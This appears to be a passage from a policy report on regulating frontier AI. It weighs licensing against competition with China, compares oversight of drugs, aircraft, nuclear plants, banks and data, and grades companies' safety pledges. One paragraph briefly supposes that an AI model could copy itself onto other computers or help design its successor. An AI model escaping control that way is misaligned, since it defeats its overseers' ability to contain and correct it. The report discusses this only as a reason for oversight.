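A related view accepts new rules but would apply them to how people use AI. Brookings comes close to this view when it asks regulators to focus more on effects than on the technology, because AI in a video game and AI in critical infrastructure call for different treatment. The same model can draft a phishing email or a letter to a landlord. Restricting its development burdens both uses, whereas a rule for banks or hospitals can match the danger in each setting. The approach also works in practice, as the Food and Drug Administration had used its ordinary licensing system to approve 950 medical devices with AI by August 2024.

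But some dangers arise before any customer uses a model. The Hugging Face breach began inside a developer's own test, so a rule for hospitals or banks would not have applied. Supporters of licensing development also argue, as Guha and colleagues note, that a company could keep its model private and still distribute the model's output. When a flaw is in the model itself, one developer can correct it more cheaply than thousands of customers can guard against it.

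Maas takes a middle position. He doubts that governments should ban AI techniques, because they often have both good and bad uses, and would have governments focus on capabilities instead. A developer would then have more duties if its model could, for example, break into secure networks, regardless of the method that produced that ability. This answers much of the objection, provided that someone can measure capabilities reliably.

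### Competition with China

Many opponents of AI rules say the United States should not adopt them while it competes with China. The argument has three premises: that rules slow American developers substantially, that the American lead is small enough to lose, and that Chinese developers would not face similar limits.

Whether rules slow developers depends on what they require. Approval before release can take a long time. Guha and colleagues cite a median of 10.1 months for standard American drug applications in 2018. California's AI law does not require approval before release. In 2023, Google offered its Bard chatbot in 180 countries but not in the EU or Canada, reportedly because of privacy rules. Bard's absence from those markets did not stop Google from developing it.

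The effect on a country's lead also depends on whether a rule delays releases or slows research. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and a rule adds two months of testing before each release. If they work on the next model during the testing, their lead in released products falls to four months and stays there. A rule that slowed research by 10% would shrink the lead by 2.4 months over two years, and the loss would keep growing.

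Any lead a country has in AI is plausibly fragile. As Guha and colleagues observe, developers have published many of the designs for advanced systems, and the software for training them is free. But this also makes it doubtful that a country could secure a lasting lead by removing its safety rules.

China does regulate its AI developers. By 2023 it required watermarks on AI-generated content. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require security assessments for some services offered to the public. But the measures exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public. A Chinese developer could therefore be freer than an American one in training and internal use, the two stages that most concern advocates of frontier regulation.

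Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the belief that a country gains security by dismantling oversight the "Regulation Sacrifice". He accepts that AI raises real national-security problems but thinks they call for stronger rules. The disagreement is partly over whether falling behind China would be worse than an accident at home, which the argument for deregulation usually assumes without saying so. In the two-team race model, a rule that bound only the leader made disaster less likely but caused the leader to lose the race. Someone who mainly fears disaster will accept such a rule, but not someone who thinks a rival's victory would be nearly as bad.

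### A government with power over AI

A government that can license or halt AI models may use the power for its own purposes. It could threaten a company whose model criticises the president, or delay an approval until the company helps with surveillance. Guha and colleagues draw a warning from the history of occupational licensing. By one account, compulsory licences for doctors, plumbers and cosmetologists, combined with racist admission policies at unions and professional schools, drove many Black Americans out of these occupations. The historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments seldom give back all the power they take in a crisis, which suggests that emergency AI powers could outlast the emergency.

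Constitutional rights and judicial review offer some protection, and a statute can add more by listing the grounds for action and requiring the regulator to publish its reasons. Without a statute, the government can still influence AI companies by buying their systems and bargaining with them in private. Courts have less to review when a president agrees to a voluntary accord with six executives than when an agency acts under a law. The objection still has considerable force against a power to approve or halt models, but less against a duty to send reports, although a regulator could leak or misuse those too.

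### Designing around the objections

Several of these problems depend on how a legislature writes the rules. Though cautious about regulating, the International Center for Law & Economics recommends periodic reviews and sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A sunset clause turns the permanent rule in the earlier example into the temporary one. But it also gives lobbyists a date to target, and a deadlocked Congress could let a good law lapse.

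Limiting rules to the largest developers addresses much of the worry about start-ups, since a company below the threshold has no compliance costs. But the threshold could measure the wrong kind of size. Guha and colleagues criticise a 2023 Senate bill that would have required licences only for companies with many users, pointing out that OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT.

Legislators can also require information before they require permission. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposed that regulators begin with voluntary disclosure, then make reporting compulsory, and audit companies against established safety standards. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, considers registers of frontier models and autonomous AI agents, from which a government could at least learn what exists and who is responsible for it. Such duties burden companies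 far less than a licence does, and they produce the knowledge that Collingridge said was missing when a technology is new. They cannot by themselves stop a dangerous release, and a legislature that adds a compulsory government review before release has in effect created a licence.

*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) gives two ways out of the Collingridge dilemma, which are to predict a technology's possible effects as early as possible and to make rules flexible. For frontier AI, flexibility includes letting a regulator update the thresholds that decide which models the law covers. The July draft of the FRONTIER Act allows only increases, which protects companies from an overreaching regulator. A regulator that could also lower the thresholds could follow the technology more closely, but it could use that power to bring a disfavoured company under the rules. A legislature that grants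 this power should therefore require evidence about capabilities for each change and let the affected companies challenge it in court.

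## How medicines, aircraft, nuclear plants, banks and personal data are overseen

Governments have already used most of the powers that lawmakers now propose for AI. American companies need permission to sell a new medicine, fly passengers in a new type of aircraft, run a nuclear reactor or open a bank. Since 2018, the EU has regulated how software handles personal data. Legislators wrote these rules before they fully understood the dangers, and economists and official inquiries have since examined some of the rules' effects.

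### Medicines

An American company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a drug if the FDA did not object on safety grounds within a set period, usually 60 days. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, used that law to keep thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for more data. The sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies elsewhere. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that the FDA's silence no longer counted as permission. It also made companies prove that a drug worked, a requirement the Becker Friedman Institute calls the Drug Efficacy Amendment.

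Before anyone takes a new drug, the company sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results with a plan for human trials. It may begin the trials after 30 days unless the agency puts them on hold. In phase 1, usually between 20 and 100 people take the drug so that researchers can find a safe dose. Phase 2 tests it on up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 typically involves 300 to 3,000 people and compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. The company can therefore give the drug to more people only as the evidence of its safety improves.

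The FDA sees a drug's trial data and inspects the factories that make it. It can stop a trial, refuse approval or withdraw approval later. The drug's maker pays for the trials and pays the agency a fee, which was about $4.3 million in fiscal year 2025 for an application with clinical data. These fees fund much of the FDA's drug work, so the agency depends partly on money from the companies it regulates.

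An agency with this power can mistakenly approve a bad drug or delay a good one. People harmed by a bad drug will probably complain, but people harmed by a delay may never learn that a treatment existed. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to weigh the two mistakes against each other. He counted an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs based on a single compound that nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

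The number of new drugs could have fallen for reasons other than the law, so Peltzman built a statistical model that matched the market before 1962 and used it to estimate how many new drugs there would have been without the amendments. His estimate was about 41 a year, according to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a summary by critics of the agency. He then compared the value of the missing drugs with the money patients saved by not buying useless ones. He concluded that, on balance, the amendments cost consumers as much as a 5–10% tax on drug purchases would.

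Economists have argued about this estimate ever since. In Britain, which did not yet require proof that a drug worked, the number of new drugs per dollar of research also fell during the 1960s, though less steeply. Some of the American decline therefore probably had other causes, such as companies having already made the easier discoveries. A count of new drugs also gives a minor variation the same weight as a breakthrough.

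The benefits are just as hard to measure. After 1962 the FDA reviewed the drugs it had allowed onto the market since 1938, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. A patient who takes an ineffective drug wastes money and may also go without an available treatment that works. According to a 1977 essay in the Cato Institute's archive, policymakers received studies like Peltzman's coolly, and there is no obvious way to tell whether the FDA approves or rejects drugs too readily.

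Later evidence suggests that how much harm approval rules do depends on what the agency is approving. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that easing the rules for generic drugs, which are copies of existing medicines, brought in more manufacturers and lowered prices. Consumers gained more from the competition than they lost through weaker incentives to invent new drugs. The paper also finds that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. A regulator that can speed up in an emergency avoids some of the harm that Peltzman described.

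His estimate is weaker evidence against AI licensing than it may seem. The FDA already reviewed drugs for safety before 1962, and the amendments mainly added a requirement to prove that a drug works. Hardly anyone proposes that AI developers prove their models useful. But the amendments also removed the FDA's deadline for reviewing drugs and gave it control over human trials, so some of the lost innovation may come from stricter safety review. Courts are still needed after approval. The FDA approved the opioid OxyContin in 1995, and lawsuits over opioids went on for decades.

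### Aircraft and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft's design before an airline can carry passengers in it. It also approves the production line and each finished aircraft. The manufacturer must show that the design meets detailed published standards. A wing, for example, must withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, and engineers can test this by bending a real wing. The FAA can demand the design data and ground every aircraft of a type at once. Taxes on tickets and fuel pay for most of its work.

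The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, so the law lets it authorise manufacturers' employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than FAA officials do, but the manufacturer pays and promotes them. At Boeing, fewer than 50 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of these employees.

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. In the original design, MCAS could move the horizontal part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight testing, Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees and extended the software to low speeds, where a reading from a single sensor could activate it. Boeing's safety assessment did not properly reflect the change, and key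 FAA officials did not know about the change when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, on a Lion Air flight. The plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157 people, bringing the total deaths to 346. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA did so two days later. The US grounding lasted 20 months.

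The FAA shared the fault with Boeing's staff. It had information about MCAS, but this was scattered among different groups of officials, and nobody at the agency worked out what the software could do after the late change. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, which became public during a congressional investigation, 39% of the responding employees who did FAA work reported potential undue pressure. In 2020 Congress barred the FAA from delegating decisions on critical design features until the agency had checked the assumptions about how pilots would react.

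The same thing could easily happen with AI. A developer might test a model thoroughly in March and give it new tools or more autonomy in May, while the regulator still relies on the March results. Developers' staff will have to do much of the testing because they know the models best. The MAX case suggests that a regulator should at least decide for itself which changes matter and require the developer to report each one before the changed model goes into use.

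Aviation also separates the people who investigate accidents from those who write the rules. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has been fully independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, since 1975. It cannot fine anyone or issue regulations, but it can examine wreckage and flight recorders, question witnesses and recommend changes. Because it did not approve the aircraft, it has less reason to defend the approval. In September 2019 it criticised the assumptions about pilots' reactions that Boeing and the FAA had relied on. Courts cannot admit the board's reports as evidence in damages suits, so companies are less afraid to take part in its investigations.

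Pilots can also report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and in most cases this protects them from FAA penalties. The reports provide information about near misses, which courts rarely hear about.

No U.S. passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025, when a collision over Washington killed 67. Better engines and airlines' fear of losing customers must also have contributed, so the record does not measure the effect of regulation alone. It does show that an industry can be large and innovative even when its products need strict approval before use.

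### Nuclear power

A company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build a reactor and to run it. The applicant must show that the plant would withstand a specified set of accidents and natural disasters. The NRC keeps inspectors permanently at every operating plant and can order a shutdown. It recovers nearly all of its budget from the industry, partly by billing applicants hourly for its staff's time. Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split it up because the two jobs were in conflict. An AI regulator in the Commerce Department could face a similar conflict, because the department's main mission is to help American business.

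Critics of licensing often point to the cost of building nuclear plants. Georgia's two newest reactors, at the Vogtle plant, were about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Regulation can raise costs directly, by requiring thicker walls or more documents, and indirectly, when a new rule forces a builder to redo finished work while interest accumulates on its loans. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, builders had to redo work at many plants under construction.

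Regulation's share of the increase is uncertain. In a 2020 paper in *Joule*, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that "soft" factors such as supervising labour accounted for more than half of the rise in American plants' costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, the shell that holds in radioactive material, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Regulation may have caused some of the soft costs, since inspections and paperwork need supervisors. But South Korea also licenses its reactors, and its costs appear to have fallen as it built a series of similar ones. Changing the rules or the design halfway through construction may raise costs more than licensing itself does.

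Congress also tried to address the risk that a nuclear company could never pay for the worst accident it might cause. In the 1950s private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant, and companies would not build reactors without protection from larger claims. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 therefore required operators to buy the available insurance, added $500 million of government cover and capped liability at the sum of the two.

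Industry money has since replaced the government's share. Each plant must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the country's reactors must contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. Together the two layers come to about $16 billion. In a serious accident, victims do not have to prove negligence. If the damage exceeds that total, Congress has promised to consider further compensation, but it has not committed to an amount.

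Every nuclear operator helps pay for a bad accident at any plant, so each has a reason to care about the others' safety. After Three Mile Island, the operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose teams inspect members' plants and compare their performance. Claims and legal costs from that accident came to about $71 million, well within the private insurance, so operators have not yet had to pay into the shared layer of coverage.

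The cap is a subsidy, since operators do not pay for the part of the risk above it. Economists' estimates of the subsidy vary widely because they depend on the probability of accidents that have hardly ever happened. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 per reactor per year, while some earlier estimates were in the tens of millions. Pricing the risk of an AI catastrophe would be harder because there is no equivalent of a reactor's operating history.

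A similar pool for AI would raise useful money but would not remove the problem in Shavell's model. If six frontier developers each had to contribute $10 billion after an accident, the pool would cover $60 billion, or 6%, of a trillion-dollar harm. A liability cap would also reduce each developer's incentive to prevent harm above the cap. The nuclear scheme is tolerable because the NRC can order precautions directly rather than leaving safety to the operator's own calculation. Congress would be taking a much greater risk if it capped AI developers' liability without a regulator that could inspect them and order precautions.

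### Banks

A bank needs a charter to open, and Rep. Jayapal's AI proposal is modeled on that requirement. Most oversight of a bank comes after it opens. Examiners review its loans, cash and management, then rate it and send it warnings. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, assigns examiners to work full-time at the largest ones, according to an older edition of the OCC's handbook. Banks pay for much of this oversight through fees. Supervisors can restrict a bank's business, remove its managers or, as a last resort, have it closed.

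Resident examiners can see far more than a regulator who reads an annual report, but they may also come to see things as the bank does. The OCC rotates them partly for this reason. American Banker reported that a review for a former head of the agency recommended moving examiners out of the big banks altogether, particularly examiners who had been there for more than five years. Examiners working together in a central office might also notice problems that several banks share. Anyone who places outside evaluators inside an AI laboratory will face the same trade-off between access and independence.

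Almost all of this supervision is secret. The OCC (2026) explains that banks speak more openly to examiners, and examiners criticise more frankly, when neither expects publication. A leaked warning could also frighten depositors into a run. But the agency concedes that secrecy makes it harder for the public to hold supervisors to account. In August 2026 it proposed to let banks share confidential information without its permission in six situations, such as merger talks, if safeguards are in place.

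The OCC's *Agencies Issue Joint Statement on Handling of Highly Sensitive Information* (2026) describes a policy under which bank examiners can read highly sensitive material at the bank instead of copying it to government computers. The agencies also promise to tell a bank about a serious data breach within 72 hours of discovering it. An AI regulator could address developers' fears about trade secrets in much the same way, by inspecting a model in the developer's own building without holding a copy of its weights.

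#### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Regulators' access to Silicon Valley Bank did not prevent its collapse on 10 March 2023. The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as technology companies deposited their cash. It put much of the money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were too large for deposit insurance to cover in full. On 9 March customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. The two amounts together were about 85% of its deposits.

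Supervisors had seen many of SVB's problems before it failed. The bank had 31 open warnings about its safety and soundness at the time, triple the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's (2023) announcement of its review. In the full review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first but also severely criticized the supervisors. In November 2021 they found six basic weaknesses in how SVB planned for withdrawals, yet nine months later they still rated it satisfactory on that point. They spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing problems, but the bank failed before they delivered it.

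The review found several reasons for the delay. Staff felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Scheduled supervision of SVB fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, while the bank was growing fast. Following a 2018 law, the Federal Reserve had also raised the asset threshold for assigning a bank to its strictest team of supervisors from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed tougher supervision of SVB by at least three years. Even after SVB crossed the new threshold, it had time to adjust, so its first official stress test was not due until 2024.

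SVB also gamed its own tests. When its model showed in April 2022 that the bank was taking more interest-rate risk than its own limits allowed, managers changed the assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits there instead of reducing the risk. An AI developer could similarly rewrite a safety evaluation that its model had failed. A standard ratio used by supervisors also made SVB's funding look more stable than it was, because it did not distinguish large uninsured deposits, which customers can withdraw within hours, from ordinary savings.

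Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), sat on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised SVB. After discussing a downgrade of SVB, officials considered removing him from the board but decided against it because his removal might have revealed confidential information, according to an inspector general's report covered by the ABA Banking Journal (2023).

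The review warrants some caution because the Federal Reserve was judging itself. Michael Barr, who led it, favoured stronger rules, and part of its criticism concerns changes made before he arrived. It acknowledges that dividing the blame is difficult on the evidence of one failure. But some of its evidence is fairly concrete. Under the rules in force before 2019, SVB would have been about 9% short of the easily sold assets it needed in December 2022 and about 17% short the following February, and would have had to fix the shortfall. We also can't tell from one collapse how many others supervisors prevented, because successful warnings stay confidential.

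Supervision has since become less strict again. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) published a set of principles it had already given its examiners, instructing them to concentrate on material financial risks. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) revised those instructions the following April. Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), considers the revised principles favourable to banks on balance. Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026) reports that the OCC is also reviewing its outstanding warnings to banks. Focusing on serious risks could help supervisors act faster, as SVB's needed to. But the shift also shows how much an agency's strictness can change under the same statute. Statutory deadlines for acting on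 a serious warning would leave less to the discretion of the agency's leaders.

### Personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the closest of the five regimes to a rule for software. It applies to organisations of any size that process the personal data of people in the EU, wherever the organisation is based. A developer can release an app without prior approval, but it needs a legal basis for using the data, such as consent. It also has to build in security, let users see or delete the data it holds about them, and be able to show that it complies.

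National authorities can demand information, inspect premises and ban particular uses of data. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is higher. In March 2023 the Italian authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in the country for about four weeks. Governments fund the authorities, and companies pay their own compliance costs.

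*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known estimate of the law's effect on new software. It checked every quarter from 2016 to 2019 which of 4.1 million apps were still available in Google's Play Store. About 100,000 apps disappeared each quarter before the law took effect in May 2018, and 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when it did. About a third of all apps left the store around that time, and the rate of new apps fell by 47.2%.

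The apps that left accounted for only about 3% of total use, so their departure alone would not have mattered much. The missing new apps could matter more, because developers cannot easily predict which apps will become popular. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Using a model of what users want, Janßen and colleagues estimate that the law would eventually reduce the value consumers get from apps by 32%. They assume that the law removes good and bad apps at random, and they do not count the value of better privacy.

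A serious problem with the comparison is that it has no unaffected group, because the GDPR reaches so far that the researchers could not find one. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared. For developers in six countries outside the EU, the figure ranged from 37.7% to 50%. Either the GDPR had about the same effect on developers outside the EU as on those inside it, or something else was removing apps worldwide.

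A critique from the University of Oxford (2022) suggests that Google's own cleanup of the Play Store was a cause of the drop in apps. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would begin removing outdated apps, and it was also getting better at detecting copies and junk. The store lost 116,654 apps in a single day more than a month before the GDPR applied. Apple, which had been removing old apps all along, saw no similar drop in its total. Europe also provided less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue, so it would be surprising if a European law had driven out a third of the world's apps.

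The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to other causes. Janßen and colleagues show that new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google did not control. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The GDPR therefore probably discouraged new apps, but the study gives no reliable figure for how many, and the claim that the law drove out a third of existing apps looks too strong.

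The share of new apps asking for sensitive permissions, such as access to a phone's location, fell from about 50% to 44%, though part of the fall continued an earlier trend. Many of the lost apps came from small developers for whom a lawyer was a large expense. California's AI law and the bills in Congress mostly exempt such companies, so the study is better evidence of what happens without an exemption than of the likely burden of rules for frontier AI.

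### What carries over to frontier models

AI has no agreed safety test, which weakens any comparison with drug or aircraft approval. Licensing without a clear standard would give officials wide discretion, and companies could not know in advance how to satisfy them. A detailed standard does not have to come first, though. Congress demanded "adequate and well-controlled" drug studies in 1962, and the FDA did not define the phrase in detail until 1970. Bank supervision depends less on a single test, because examiners keep reviewing banks and can revise their judgments. They may do so too slowly, as happened with Silicon Valley Bank.

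AI models also differ from drugs and reactors in how easily they can be copied. The FAA could ground the MAX because each aircraft was a large object with a known owner. Once a model's weights have been published or stolen, anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and no recall will retrieve every copy. If a model stays on the developer's computers, however, the company can withdraw or alter it for every customer within hours, much faster than a drug maker can recall a drug from pharmacies. Approval before release therefore matters most for models whose weights the developer plans to publish, because it may be the last point at which anyone can prevent their spread.

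Some existing rules apply before a product is released or when a company uses something only internally. The FDA regulates a drug from its first human trial, the NRC licenses a reactor before it produces electricity, and the GDPR covers personal data that a company uses only internally. A legislature that wanted to supervise AI training and internal use would therefore have precedents, although an AI model, unlike a drug in a trial, could copy itself onto another computer or help design its successor. The most useful idea to borrow from drug trials is probably the gradual increase in exposure. A developer could run a new model in isolation, then give it to a few employees, and only later connect it to the company's main systems, with a regulator able to object at each step.

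| Feature | Where it exists | Does it carry over to frontier models? |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure that grows in stages | Medicines | Yes, including for internal use, but somebody must still decide what counts as passing each stage |
| Proof of safety before release | Medicines, aircraft, nuclear plants | Partly, because there is no agreed test; most valuable for models with published weights |
| Checks by the company's own staff | Aircraft | Only if the regulator reviews new and critical features itself and hears about late changes |
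| Independent accident investigation | Aircraft | Yes, if developers must keep records and report incidents and near misses |
| Compulsory insurance with a shared pool | Nuclear plants | For moderate harms; the pool would be too small for a catastrophe, and a cap weakens incentives |
| Resident examiners with confidential access | Banks | Yes, including before release, with rotation and deadlines for acting on warnings |
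| Stricter rules above a size threshold | Banks | Yes, but a fast-growing developer could outrun rules with long transition periods |
| Fines based on revenue, with reach abroad | Personal data | Against companies with revenue to lose; little use against anonymous users of copied weights |
| Recall or grounding | Medicines, aircraft | Yes for models on the developer's own computers; no once copies have spread |

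## What company self-regulation did and missed

Before any law covered frontier models, the companies building them made public safety promises, known as voluntary commitments because no law obliges a company to keep them. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight such commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased weights from theft, and reward outsiders who reported flaws.

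### Grading the 2023 promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how far the 16 companies could show they had kept the eight commitments. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed in about three quarters of the 480 cases and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

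The companies averaged 53% of the points. OpenAI came first with 25 out of 30 (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed a year after the first group. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. Half of the companies scored zero on rewards for outsiders who report flaws, which is surprising because such rewards work only if people know about them.

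A zero in this study means that a company published no adequate evidence, not necessarily that it broke a promise. Companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements secret, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Some of the high scores are too generous. The best average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, mostly because companies that make no such models got full marks. Meta earned its point for protecting children by working with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

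The study also can't show whether the promises changed anyone's behaviour. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies, but the members may already have been doing more of this work. The study does establish a flaw in the design. The White House created no mechanism for checking whether companies kept their word, so outsiders who searched company publications could not confirm nearly half of what the companies had promised.

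### What a safety framework promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies made more demanding promises. Each promised to decide in advance what level of risk from a model was intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not bring the risk below that level. Each also promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would do this. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty had not published one, including all three Chinese signatories.

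The frameworks that companies did publish mostly consist of if-then rules. For example, if tests show that a model could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, the developer must add specified safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security around the weights. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer should delay the model.

These policies have had some effect. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. In a review of its policy, Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to build better filters for chemical and biological weapons requests, which it switched on for the relevant models in May 2025. The voluntary policies also gave legislators a model, and California, New York and the EU have since made such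 frameworks compulsory for some developers.

The frameworks are often weakly worded, however. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of them on 65 criteria, many adapted from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and that of Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would reach 54%, so the low scores are only partly due to the science being immature. For example, seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, which other industries have used for decades.

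Many companies leave themselves wide discretion. They say they "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate", and it is often unclear who could veto a release. Several judge their models' risks relative to those of competitors' models. If every company permits itself whatever risk its rivals take, standards across the industry can fall without anyone breaking a rule.

Stelling and colleagues graded written policies, and a company may act more or less carefully than its policy requires. Their standard is also demanding for such a young industry. But vague wording matters more now that California can fine large developers for violating their own frameworks, because a promise to act "as appropriate" is very hard to violate.

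### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) dropped this commitment.

The company's main reason was competition. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" (reprinted in Futurism).

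The thresholds had also proved hard to apply. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are usually available by the time such a trial ends. Anthropic added that the federal government had shown little interest in safety rules, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report in which RAND, an American research organisation, judged that securing a model's weights against the most capable state hackers is currently impossible.

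Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report another argument that the pledge gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could lead to a pause. They also point out that the pledge had never been absolute. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the next version let it do so whenever a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression that the pledge was binding.

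The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company kept its existing safeguards, but protection against theft of its weights by foreign states is now only a recommendation for the industry. It also began publishing a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some that only its staff use. The policy requires outside experts to review these reports only in narrow circumstances, so Anthropic is still largely "grading its own homework", as Williams and Freund put it. They disliked the new policy at first but came to prefer it to a promise the company would not have kept.

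They are probably right about that, but the episode weakens the case for relying on voluntary pledges. A pledge to pause matters only if it holds when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew this one before the situation it feared had arisen. Anthropic, itself a competitor, justified the withdrawal with the race argument from economic theory. It also draws the same conclusion, writing in its policy that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers.

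A company can also change the thresholds in its framework. In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons applied to models that could "significantly help" groups such as a moderately funded team with expert support. By July, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) required that a model be able to stand in for a world-leading specialist from design to deployment. The new threshold was harder to meet in that respect, but it also covered weapons about as harmful as COVID-19, whereas the earlier one covered only those far worse. Both changes may have been sensible, but Anthropic didn't need anyone else's agreement to make them.

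### The grades in July 2026

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own, and that some companies had made these promises depend on what competitors did. The institute is an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Its index is the most recent grading comparable to Wang and colleagues', but it covers general safety practice instead of a fixed list of promises.

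For the 2026 AI Safety Index, seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Overall, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic scored 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4 and a C is 2. No company got more than a C- for "existential safety", which includes plans for keeping control of AI much more capable than today's.

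| Grading | What the graders examined | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence that 16 companies kept their 2023 promises | OpenAI, 83.3% | Apple, 13.3% |
| Stelling and colleagues | The text of 12 safety frameworks | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices at nine companies | Anthropic, C+ | xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, F |

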